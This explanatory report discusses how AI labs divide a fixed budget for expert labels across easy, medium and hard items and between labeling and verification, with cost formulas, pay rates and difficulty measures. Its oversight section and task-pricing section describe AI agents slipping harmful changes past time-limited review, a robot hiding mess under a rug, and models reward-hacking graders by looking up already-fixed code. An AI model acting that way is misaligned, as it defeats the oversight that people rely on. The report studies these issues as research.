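# Dividing a Fixed Budget of Expert Labels Between Easy, Medium and Hard Items, and Between Labeling and Verification

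## The budget, the labels and the question

AI developers pay physicians, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write tasks for language models, answer them, grade the models' output and check other specialists' work. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). But each project has a fixed budget and a limited number of expert hours, so someone has to decide how many easy, medium and hard items to send to the experts and how much of their time to reserve for checking.

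Suppose a lab has $1 million to spend on physicians and wants a model that answers medical questions better. It could buy answers to thousands of routine questions about drug doses or normal blood counts. The same money would buy far fewer answers to diagnostic puzzles, where a specialist has to read a long case history and weigh several diseases against each other. Or the lab could instead pay for second opinions on the labels it already owns, some of which are wrong. Most labs will want a mixture, and the right one depends on prices, which questions the model already answers well, how many of the old labels are wrong, and the lab's goal.

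### What the experts produce

An expert label is an answer, grade, preference or rubric that a specialist supplies to train or test a model. A preference is a judgment that one output is better than another. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights, for scoring an answer. An item is the question, task or model output that a label applies to.

Developers use these labels in three ways. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains a pretrained model on prompts paired with good responses. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, write the quantity that training reduces as the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x. Training therefore raises the probability of the response in the dataset. An expert who supplies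 that response has to write all of it, which for a diagnostic puzzle may mean a page of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning instead uses labels to help score answers that the model produces itself. Each score is called a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. In arithmetic or programming, a computer can often do the scoring once someone has supplied a correct answer or a set of tests. Much of medicine and finance has no such automatic check, so experts have to set the standard. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model uses reference answers from medical and scientific datasets to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, marking each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubric then supplies the reward for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same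 item.

In such a scheme, a small number of expert judgments can guide training on many more items. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite users' questions as better search queries, a task from financial services. Their experts graded about 100 pairs of question and rewrite from 0 to 2. They explained each grade by whether the rewrite kept the question's point, kept its names and figures, made it more specific, and was well formed. The researchers turned these explanations into instructions for a second model, which scored the rewrites throughout training on a set of 79,000 questions.

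Preferences can also be used to train a model. Direct preference optimization, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues study, takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward.

The remaining use is measurement, which doesn't change the model. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built for OpenAI from 1,320 work tasks in 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours each on average. To grade a model, experts in the occupation look at the request and rank two or more pieces of finished work without being told who or what made them. Each comparison took more than an hour. For the published results on 220 of the tasks, each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, measuring one model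 takes nearly 2,000 hours of expert time.

One group of experts can serve several of these purposes. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Their comments become rubrics and evaluation criteria. For a separate test, physicians wrote their own answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a different panel of physicians compared those answers with the models'. A lab that wants a fair test has to keep some labels out of training, since a model can do well on items it was trained on without being any better at the rest.

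### Labeling and verification

Verification is expert time spent checking an existing label, a model's answer, or an automated grader (a model that scores other models' outputs in place of a person). Labeling gives the lab information about an item it knew nothing about, while verification changes how far the lab should trust information it already has. When a second physician rereads a labeled case, the dataset doesn't grow, but agreement gives the lab more reason to believe the label. If the two physicians disagree, the lab can correct the label, throw it out or ask a third. The value of checking therefore depends heavily on the error rate, the share of labels that are wrong.

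Patwardhan and colleagues used experts for both labeling and verification. Professionals wrote the tasks and produced the work that the models' output would later be compared with. Other experts then reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average, with revisions between reviews. Bansal and colleagues verified their automated grader. Before using its scores for training, they compared them with held-out expert grades to check whether the grader ranked good rewrites above bad ones.

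When a physician grades a model's answer, the grade can be either a label or verification. It is a label if it goes into training data or a test score, and verification if its purpose is to decide whether to accept the answer or fix it. Reinforcement learning researchers call a domain "verifiable" when a program can check the answers, but verification in this report always takes expert time.

### The budget problem

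Sort the items into difficulty levels h (easy, medium and hard) by some stated measure, which may be difficulty for people or difficulty for a model. Let n_h be the number of new labels bought at level h, c_h the price of one of them, v the money spent on verification and B the whole budget. The lab then has to

choose n_easy, n_medium, n_hard and v to maximize U(n_easy, n_medium, n_hard, v),

subject to c_easy·n_easy + c_medium·n_medium + c_hard·n_hard + v ≤ B,

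with none of the four amounts negative. U is the goal expressed as a number, such as the trained model's accuracy.

The constraint is simple arithmetic, and c_h usually rises with difficulty. U is harder to handle because nobody knows it in advance and its parts depend on each other. Labels for easy items may improve the model on hard ones, and verification may make existing labels more valuable, so a lab can't settle the number of hard labels before considering verification.

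The marginal value of each kind of spending is the improvement that the next dollar buys. For labels at level h, this is the gain in U from one more label, divided by c_h. If the next hard label would help three times as much as the next easy one but costs ten times as much, the next dollar should go to easy items rather than hard ones. At the best split, every kind of spending that receives money has the same marginal value, because otherwise the lab could do better by moving a dollar from one to another. Any kind that receives no money must have a marginal value no higher than this, even on its first dollar.

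Each published version of the problem covers part of it. Wang and colleagues give a share r of the budget to supervised fine-tuning and 1 − r to reinforcement learning, and look for good values of r. They leave out the cost of computing because, by their figures, human annotation at $0.50 to $1 per example costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as the computation to train on it. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) divides a budget among three kinds of label, one of which is free. It assigns each data point to one of the three at random, with probabilities that depend on the data point, and requires only that the expected total cost stay within the budget B.

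Work on demographic and other groups comes closest to the choice between difficulty levels. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) fix the total number of training examples and choose what share comes from each group, such as older and younger patients in a set of skin images. Difficulty levels can take the place of these groups. But the budget is a number of examples, which in effect gives every label the same price, so a lab that pays more for hard items has to add the price differences.

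### The goal decides the split

"Best overall accuracy", "best accuracy on hard items" and "most precise measurement" are different functions U, and they lead to different ways of spending the budget. Overall accuracy is an average over levels, weighted by how often users ask questions at each level. Accuracy on hard items ignores the other levels. For measurement, the model's accuracy is a fixed unknown number, and the aim is to estimate it with as little random error as possible.

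An invented example shows the difference. It leaves out medium items and verification. An easy label costs $50 and a hard one $500, and nine in ten of the users' questions are easy. If the lab uses the labels for training, a model trained on n easy labels gets a fraction 5/√n of easy questions wrong, and one trained on n hard labels gets 15/√n of hard questions wrong. Labels at one level don't improve accuracy at the other. If the lab uses the labels for measurement, the labeled items test a model that gets 80% of easy questions and half of the hard ones right. The table shows three ways to spend $1 million.

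| Share of budget spent on hard items | Easy labels | Hard labels | Overall error after training | Error on hard items after training | 95% margin of error when measuring overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 14,000 | 600 | 9.9% | 61% | ±0.72 points |
| 50% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.2% | 47% | ±0.77 points |
| 90% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 13.6% | 35% | ±1.59 points |

The even split gives the best overall accuracy, the 90% split is far better on hard items, and the 30% split gives the most precise measurement, though only narrowly. If only hard items mattered, the lab should spend everything on them, which would reduce their error to 34% but leave the easy questions with no training. Different prices or learning curves would change which splits are best, and the 90% split would have less of an advantage if easy labels also helped on hard items.

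The goal also affects how much verification the labels need. A wrong answer in a test set lowers the score of every model that gets the question right, for as long as the test is in use, while the same mistake in a training set is one example among thousands.

Two older fields study such choices. Active learning means choosing which items to label, often those on which the current model is least certain, instead of labeling a random sample. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, means choosing observations in advance for the information they will give about a stated quantity. The related question of how to divide a survey sample among parts of a population goes back at least to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934, according to Rolf and colleagues. The simplest forms of active learning assume that the labeler is always right and charges the same for every question, but neither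 assumption holds for physicians labeling diagnostic puzzles.

### Oversight as a matter of cost

In AI safety research, "scalable oversight" originally meant the problem of supervising an AI system well when each good judgment takes a lot of time or money. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans an office. Its designers care about how satisfied a user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on visible dirt might push the mess under a rug.

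They suggested combining a few expensive evaluations with frequent use of an imperfect substitute. In their formal setting, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is judged on all of them. That fraction may be chosen at random. In the variant they found most interesting, a form of active learning, the system requests the reward on the attempts from which it would learn the most.

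The term later came to emphasize the worry that people may be unable to judge a model's work. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In an Alignment Forum post, Ansh Radhakrishnan also starts from models that are more capable than their overseers. Radhakrishnan distinguishes scalable oversight, which strengthens the overseer (for instance by having a second copy of the model argue against the first), from weak-to-strong generalization, which tries to make a strong model learn the right thing from a weak overseer's faulty labels.

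Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks this emphasis is wrong. In the 2024 post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris argues that the central case is one where AI systems take many actions and a person could eventually understand any one of them, but only by spending far more time than the project can give it. An example from the discussion under the post is an AI agent that submits a change to a large program. To decide whether the change is good and whether it opens a security hole, the reviewer has to understand the agent's tests and some of the surrounding code. A project with many such changes has to set an oversight budget per action, and that budget determines how subtle a harmful action can be before reviewers miss it. If the medical lab spread its $1 million over 100,000 model answers, it would have $10 for each,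 enough for three minutes of a physician who charges $200 an hour.

Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between "too expensive to judge" and "impossible to judge" disappears for actions so subtle that judging one would use up the whole project's money. But on this view, much of the danger comes from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. It seems quite plausible that such a system could do something harmful that a few minutes of review would miss, but implausible that it could do something harmful that reviewers would miss even if they spent an AI project's entire budget.

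If larger models learn from fewer examples, the best way to train them may be to buy far fewer labels and pay much more for each. Shlegeris therefore asks for research on how label quality trades against quantity as models grow. Mallen and Belrose (2024) take up that request in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* and return to the cost-based definition. They ask how to make it cheaper to bring out a capability that a model may already have, such as spotting security holes in code.

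Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput from latency. Throughput is too low when the budget buys too few labels of the required quality, which is the problem the formula above describes. Latency is too high when labels arrive too late, for example when agents sit idle until someone approves their next step. The formula has no term for time, so a lab that needs quick answers would have to add one.

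This argument rests on plausibility and assumes that the systems that matter first will do work that experts can judge with enough effort. If no expert can judge an answer at any price, c_h is effectively infinite and no division of B will help. Radhakrishnan offers a partial way around this. Some fields may be as difficult as the ones people can't evaluate but still have answers that people can check, and designing secure cryptographic protocols is a possible example. A lab could buy strong labels in those fields and hope that what the model learns carries over to the fields people can't evaluate.

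## What an expert label costs as items get harder

The budget formula needs a price c_h for one usable label at each difficulty level. A lab can build that price from hours:

c = w × (t_label + t_review) / a

Here w is the hourly rate, t_label is the time an expert spends producing the label, t_review is the time another expert spends reviewing it, and a is the share of labels that reviewers accept. Dividing by a accounts for the rejected work. If reviewers accept 60% of labels, the lab pays for an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, attempts per usable label.

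The figures below are illustrative. The easy item might be a question about a normal blood count and the hard one a diagnostic puzzle.

| | Easy item | Hard item | How many times it raises the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly rate | $50 | $200 | 4 |
| Labeling and reviewing time | 9 minutes | 4 hours | 27 |
| Share of labels accepted | 97% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Cost per accepted label | about $7.70 | about $1,330 | about 170 |

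Most of the difference comes from time. If the $200 physician did both jobs, the hard label would still cost about 43 times as much as the easy one. Researchers don't usually assume ratios this large. In their work on easy training data, for instance, Peter Hase and colleagues assume that a hard label costs only twice as much.

The formula uses the same hourly rate for the labeler and the reviewer. If the reviewer is more senior, the numerator becomes w_label × t_label + w_review × t_review. The formula also gives no value to rejected labels, although someone can often repair them. If an extra hour of expert time fixed every rejected hard label, the average cost would be $200 × (4 + 0.4 × 1), or $880, instead of $1,330.

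Reviewing gets slower as items get harder, because a reviewer can't quickly tell whether a difficult answer is right. Sometimes a second expert has to solve the item without seeing the first expert's answer, as experts did for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. A lenient reviewer raises the acceptance rate a and so lowers c, but lets more wrong labels through, so two suppliers' prices are comparable only at the same error rate.

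### Advertised rates, pay and the lab's bill

Job advertisements are the easiest evidence to find on hourly rates. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compiles rates from the public job boards of platforms that recruit experts, which the site checks every hour. Its December 5, 2026 figures cover the preceding 28 days, and 3,988 open roles listed an hourly rate on December 4. Among roles open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour both for mathematics and science and for red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and AI safety. The next table compares platforms within a field.

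| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Advertised pay depends more on the platform than on the field. The highest medians differ by less than a factor of two across fields, while medians within a field differ between platforms by a factor of almost four to ten. Some of the difference between platforms reflects where they hire. For law, medicine and finance combined, Surge AI's median is 25 times that of the lowest-paying platform across all countries, but 12.5 times among roles open to US residents. A category such as "medicine and nursing" may also combine specialists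 with junior staff. So a lab can't use this table to find the going rate for a physician, though $200 an hour for a hard item is within the range that platforms advertise.

News stories tend to quote the top of that range. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. These are offers in particular openings, as EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* points out, and they don't show how many paid hours a contractor can get. The same article reports an average of $110 an hour at Mercor in October 2026. If Mercor's 30,000 contractors share the $4 million a day that The Star reported, each gets about $133 a day, or a little over an hour's work at $110 an hour. The two figures come from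 different reports, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests few of these experts work full days.

Pay can also fall below the advertised rate. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man who graded chatbot answers for $15 an hour. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he earned about $11.25 an hour overall.

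The lab pays more than the expert receives, because the supplier has to cover its own costs and profit. Mercor, one such supplier, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make foundation models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on the company's financial documents. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

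If contractors receive two-thirds of the bill, the lab pays $1.50 for every dollar of expert pay. The easy label in the example then costs $11.60 and the hard one $2,000. The ratio between them stays the same, but the same budget buys a third fewer of each. Mercor's overall share needn't apply to every contract, and a supplier might charge a higher markup on work that few others can do. Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. It expects this to come from growth and a different mix of business, so the bill for an hour of a physician's time won't necessarily rise at the same rate.

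### Prices of reinforcement-learning tasks

For reinforcement learning, labs often buy finished tasks instead of hours of expert time. A task is a prompt together with a grader, which is usually automated. It runs inside an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, that determines which actions the model can take and what they do. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, collected prices from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs. They spoke to nine and received written answers from the other nine.

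Several interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A price of $20,000 was possible for very complex software engineering, but rare. These are rough estimates from people in the trade, some of whom sell these products, not a sample of contracts. Still, they are consistent with the unit-cost formula, under which the illustrative hard label costs $2,000 after the supplier's share.

The environment costs extra. A copy of a website sells for around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. One environment may support hundreds of tasks, so its cost per task depends on how many the lab orders. Spread over 200 tasks, the $20,000 copy adds $100 to each and the $300,000 copy adds $1,500. This complicates the budget problem, in which every label at a given difficulty level costs the same. A lab that needs a new environment for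 its hard items pays a large sum before it gets the first item, so buying only a handful of hard tasks may be the worst choice.

Two founders separately told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to tasks cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights, which let the supplier sell the same tasks to other labs. The extra money keeps rivals from using the tasks but doesn't make them any better for training.

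Much of the labor goes into the grader, because models find ways to get a high score without doing the task (reward hacking). In one example from the interviews, a model asked to fix a bug could look up later versions of the code where the bug was already fixed. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader secure. In the formula, this means a longer t_review, a lower a, or both.

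### The case for expensive tasks

Mechanize, a company that builds and sells such tasks, argues that labs should pay more for each one. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the computing that a lab spends when it trains on a task. They assume that the model writes 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each attempt, at $15 per million tokens, and makes 64 attempts. They also assume that the lab uses the task in five training runs:

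- one attempt costs 0.5 × $15 = $7.50
- 64 attempts cost 64 × $7.50 = $480
- five runs cost 5 × $480 = $2,400

They argue that it makes little sense to save money by buying a poor task for $100 if running it uses $2,400 of computing.

The arithmetic is right, but the total cost is proportional to each input. In August 2025, attempts on the most demanding tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in their experience, which gives $480 over five runs. The $2,400 figure came from projecting that attempts would be five times as long a year later. With 16 attempts instead of 64, it drops to $600. The price of $15 per million tokens is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. That price is a fair measure of the lab's cost if it could have sold the same computing to customers, but too high if the computers would otherwise have been idle.

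The argument also depends on how much better an expensive task is. Suppose a task bought for p dollars uses k dollars of computing, and its training gain is proportional to p^β, where β is between 0 and 1. If gains simply add up across tasks, a fixed sum for tasks and computing together buys the most improvement when

p = βk / (1 − β).

The best price rises in proportion to computing, as Erdil and colleagues predict. If k is $2,400 and β is 0.5, doubling the price makes a task 41% more useful, and the lab should pay $2,400 per task. If β is 0.1 instead, doubling the price makes a task only 7% more useful, and the lab should pay about $270. Erdil and colleagues give no measurement of the relationship between price and usefulness, and they have an interest in its being strong because they sell elaborate tasks.

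Mechanize predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. When Barber and Denain did their interviews some months later, most prices were still below that. Barber and Denain quote the $2,400 estimate and conclude that cheap tasks may waste computing, but this repeats Mechanize's argument without testing it.

Computing costs also change the relative price of easy and hard items. Suppose the lab trains on both items from the first table, and an attempt at the easy one takes 10,000 tokens. Under Mechanize's other assumptions, the easy item uses $48 of computing and the hard one $2,400. With labels, the totals are about $56 and $3,730, so the hard item costs 67 times as much as the easy one, compared with 170 times for labels alone. A lab with one budget for labels and computing should use these totals. Wang and colleagues leave computing out, which can mislead for long tasks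 with dozens of attempts.

### How tight the label budget is

Dividing the budget carefully matters because labs can't easily afford all the expert labels they want. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the combined estimated 2024 revenue of large labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the computing cost of training leading models of that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The labeling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

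The two totals cover different activities. Revenue includes everything the labeling companies sold, whether or not it went into those models. The computing figure covers only each model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments and the cost of building data centers. Zhu and Kang state this restriction and call the result a comparison with marginal computing. To find its largest expense, a lab would have to add the cost of the experiments.

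They also compare labeling and computing costs for two individual models. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 samples and $500,000 of computing for its reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 per human label, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 annotations, which would cost $60,000 at the same price. MiniMax's developers reported no labeling cost, so the ratio for their model depends on the assumed price. At the $7.70 of the easy item above, MiniMax's data would cost about $1.1 million, roughly twice the computing. At the hard item's $1,330, it would cost $186 million, so the ratio reflects the assumed difficulty of the items as much as the model.

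The opposing view is that individual data points matter much less to AI progress than researchers and the computing they use for experiments. One estimate is that progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on data points made by human experts stayed at about $100 million a year. The estimate excludes research into better ways of making data, such as finding a better mixture of web pages, because a researcher can do that without understanding any single page. Proponents also argue that AI now does much of the work of generating data, and that models improve in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity even though their developers don't seem to hire many specialists to label data.

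Some spending figures support this view. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The computing figure is far larger, even allowing for the difference in the companies' sizes. On the other hand, a limit of $100 million a year would now be severe. Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, according to 茄子. If 91% of that came from model developers, they were spending about $1.8 billion a year with Mercor alone, enough for 18 companies to spend $100 million each. They presumably expect some benefit, but their spending doesn't show how much slower progress would be without it. The 25% figure is a judgment that nobody has tested by experiment.

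The claim about specialists is also hard to check. Platforms advertise for mathematicians and scientists, but the listings in the rate card don't identify which lab will use the work. Another part of the argument is that most labeling requires generally good judgment rather than more expertise than the model has. If that held for the diagnostic puzzle, a $50 labeler could replace the $200 physician, and with the same time and acceptance rate the hard label would cost $333. The argument seems plausible for checking whether an answer is clear and follows instructions, but less so for choosing between two rare diseases.

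Both sides can be right, because they compare the cost of labels with different things. Labels may cost three times as much as final training runs and still be a small part of a research budget if experiments use most of the computing. The label budget can also be tight even when it is a small part of the total, since a team with $1 million for physicians can't spend the money set aside for chips.

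A lab may also run out of reviewer time before it runs out of money. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. If trusted reviewers are scarce, the lab must also keep the sum over difficulty levels of n_h × t_review / a within the reviewers' available hours. Suppose review takes one of the four hours spent on a hard item and three of the nine minutes spent on an easy one. A usable hard label then takes 1.67 reviewer hours, as much as 32 easy ones. A lab with plenty of money and few reviewers would compare items by this 32 to 1 ratio rather than the 170 to 1 ratio in dollars.

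### Paying for time, accepted items or results

When a lab pays by the hour, it bears the risk that an item takes longer than expected. This suits hard items whose labeling time nobody can predict, since an expert loses no pay by rereading a case history. But the supplier also earns more when work goes slowly, and if the lab pays for hours spent on rejected labels, the supplier has no direct reason to avoid them.

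With a fixed price per accepted item, the supplier bears the cost of slow work and rejections. An expert who is paid $800 for each accepted label on a hard item, takes four hours per label and has 60% accepted earns $120 an hour. If the expert picks items that officially count as hard but take two hours and pass 90% of the time, the rate rises to $360. Suppliers therefore have a reason to choose the easiest items that still meet the definition of hard, and to do whatever satisfies reviewers fastest. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about contractors who have a language model do the work. The lab needs a measure of difficulty that suppliers can't easily game, and reviewers who don't share the supplier's interest in a high acceptance rate.

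A lab can also pay for results. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises finished datasets on these terms. Labs in its Trusted Program may train on a full dataset, test the resulting model, and pay only if the data improves the metrics that matter. This comes closest to paying for marginal value, and the supplier gains nothing by including hard items that don't improve the model.

Results-based payment has its own weaknesses. The supplier does best with data that resembles the agreed test, even if the model gets no better at anything else. If the test contains few hard items, the supplier has little reason to provide them. If the contract counted any rise in the score as success, random variation would get the seller paid for a useless dataset about half the time, so the two sides need a threshold well above the noise. The seller also depends on the lab to train competently and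 report the result honestly, which may be why Surge AI limits the offer to labs it trusts. Results-based payment is easier for an existing dataset that the seller can offer to someone else than for a custom order requiring 4,000 hours of physicians' time.

### What data valuation can price

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even with very low wages, the result was 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model. They use this to argue that the people who wrote the text deserve compensation. The estimate prices labor and doesn't measure how much any part of the text improved the model. Labor and improvement can differ for expert labels too, since an expert can spend four hours on a label that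 the model learns nothing from.

Data valuation instead values a label by how much it improves the model. Data Shapley, a well-known method, borrows a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. If the labels in a dataset are added one at a time, a label's value is the improvement in the model when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. An exact calculation would require training a model on every subset of the data, 2^n of them for n labels, so researchers approximate.

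Such values are useful for sharing out a payment among suppliers or finding harmful labels, but less useful for deciding what to buy next. Suppose labels A and B contain the same information, so that either one raises accuracy by 2 points and adding the other has no further effect. The method values each at 1 point, but the first one a lab buys adds 2 points and the second adds nothing. The values also change with the model, the test and the rest of the dataset, and the lab can only calculate them once it has the labels. To set a price beforehand, it would have to buy a small sample at each difficulty level, measure the gain and assume that more labels of the same kind will have a similar effect.

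## How to tell which items are hard before paying for answers

A lab has to sort its items into difficulty levels before it can buy a sample of labels at each level. It can sort them by how hard they are for people or for the model, and these two rankings often differ greatly.

### Measures for people and measures for models

Difficulty for people can mean the school grade or training that an item requires, an expert's rating, the time an answer takes, how often equally qualified people disagree, or the number of reasoning steps. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) also uses the length of the question and of the answer. An expert can assign a grade or a rating after reading the question, but someone has to solve the item before anyone can count the steps, and two experts have to answer it before anyone can compare their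 answers.

The simplest measures for a model are loss and pass rate. Loss is the quantity that supervised fine-tuning reduces. It is 0.11 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and 2.3 when it gives 10%. The pass rate is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. Both describe a single model. Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare questions and students, takes the results of many test takers and estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every test taker together. Its one-parameter form, also known as the Rasch model, is

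P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

| | Item of difficulty −1 | Item of difficulty 1 | Item of difficulty 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model of ability 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Model of ability −1 | 50% | 12% | 2% |

In the formula, a model's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty, and the chance is even when the two are equal. A program fits the formula by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the record of which models got which items right most probable. If every model has answered every item, ranking the items by fitted difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by the share of models that failed them. The two orders can differ when models have answered different items, because a question that only strong models attempted looks too easy if judged by its failure share alone.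 The formula gives each item one difficulty for all models, so it can't describe a model that is strong in pharmacology and weak in radiology.

### How far the two kinds of difficulty diverge

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted this formula to results for six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, with 4,354 to 5,870 models per dataset. They then split each dataset into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. The difficulty order barely changed when they used a random quarter of the models. Newer models left out of the fit also scored lower in the harder bins. They tried versions of the formula with more parameters, but one of them put questions that no model could answer near the middle of the scale.

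They then compared the fitted difficulties with human measures using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Dataset | Human measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
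| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | Answer length | −0.28 |

Most of the other correlations were below 0.3 in absolute value. A third-grade question about pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth for models, while a postgraduate question about depositing thin films was in the easiest tenth.

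The data could explain some of this. The MATH items all came from the dataset's highest difficulty level, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken any correlation. A wrong answer key also makes an item look hard, but Kordi and colleagues found no systematic mislabeling when they reviewed items in the hardest bins. In GSM8K they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the bin. A lab whose labels were checked less thoroughly might find more.

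Length and step counts are also crude measures of how hard people find a question. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had better data, the answers of more than 300 medical students to each of 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They fitted the Rasch model to 21 language models' answers, and the resulting difficulties had a correlation of only 0.13 with the students'. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by more than 90% of the models. This partly explains the low correlation, because model errors can't reliably rank questions that nearly every model gets right. For the medical lab, it also means that a model would learn little from many of the questions that medical students find hard.

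Items that are easy for people can also be hard for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each original prompt had to make at least one of five leading models fail in four attempts, and at least three of four people had to solve it without aids. People got 91% of the final originals right and typically took a minute. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, the five best got 96% to 98% of all prompts right on a single try, but the weakest got 69%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

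Among Kelly and colleagues' candidate prompts, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Across 19 kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The researchers had picked these prompts because models failed them, so the negative correlation may be weaker or absent for ordinary questions. Still, in the final test, models did no better on originals that all four people solved (89%) than on those that only three solved (93%).

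### Why a budget needs both

Human difficulty mainly drives the cost of a label, while model difficulty mainly drives what the label can teach. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a label improves the model only if the model would have got the item wrong. The cost per useful label is then the price divided by the model's error rate. With the earlier illustrative prices of $7.70 and $1,330, this gives:

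| | Model gets 95% right | Model gets 60% right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for people | $154 | $19 |
| Hard for people | $26,600 | $3,325 |

A lab that sorts items only by human difficulty would treat the two cells in each row alike, and could pay $26,600 for a correction when $3,325 would buy one on a different hard item. A lab that sorts only by model difficulty would miss that prices within each column differ by a factor of more than 170. In the budget formula, h should therefore stand for a combination of human and model difficulty, which gives nine kinds of item if each has three levels.

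The table isn't enough to decide where to spend the budget. Correcting a mistake in counting mugs may not improve diagnosis, and in reinforcement learning an item the model never solves can be as useless as one it always solves.

### Estimating difficulty without answers

Pass rates, loss and item response theory can measure how hard an item is for a model, but they all require correct answers, which the budget was supposed to buy. This isn't a problem if the lab already has labels for the items or a program can check the answers. *ThinkPrior* (2026) describes a way to estimate difficulty from other models' earlier results, before the lab has sampled its own model on the items. That can save computing, but someone still had to provide a way to grade those earlier results.

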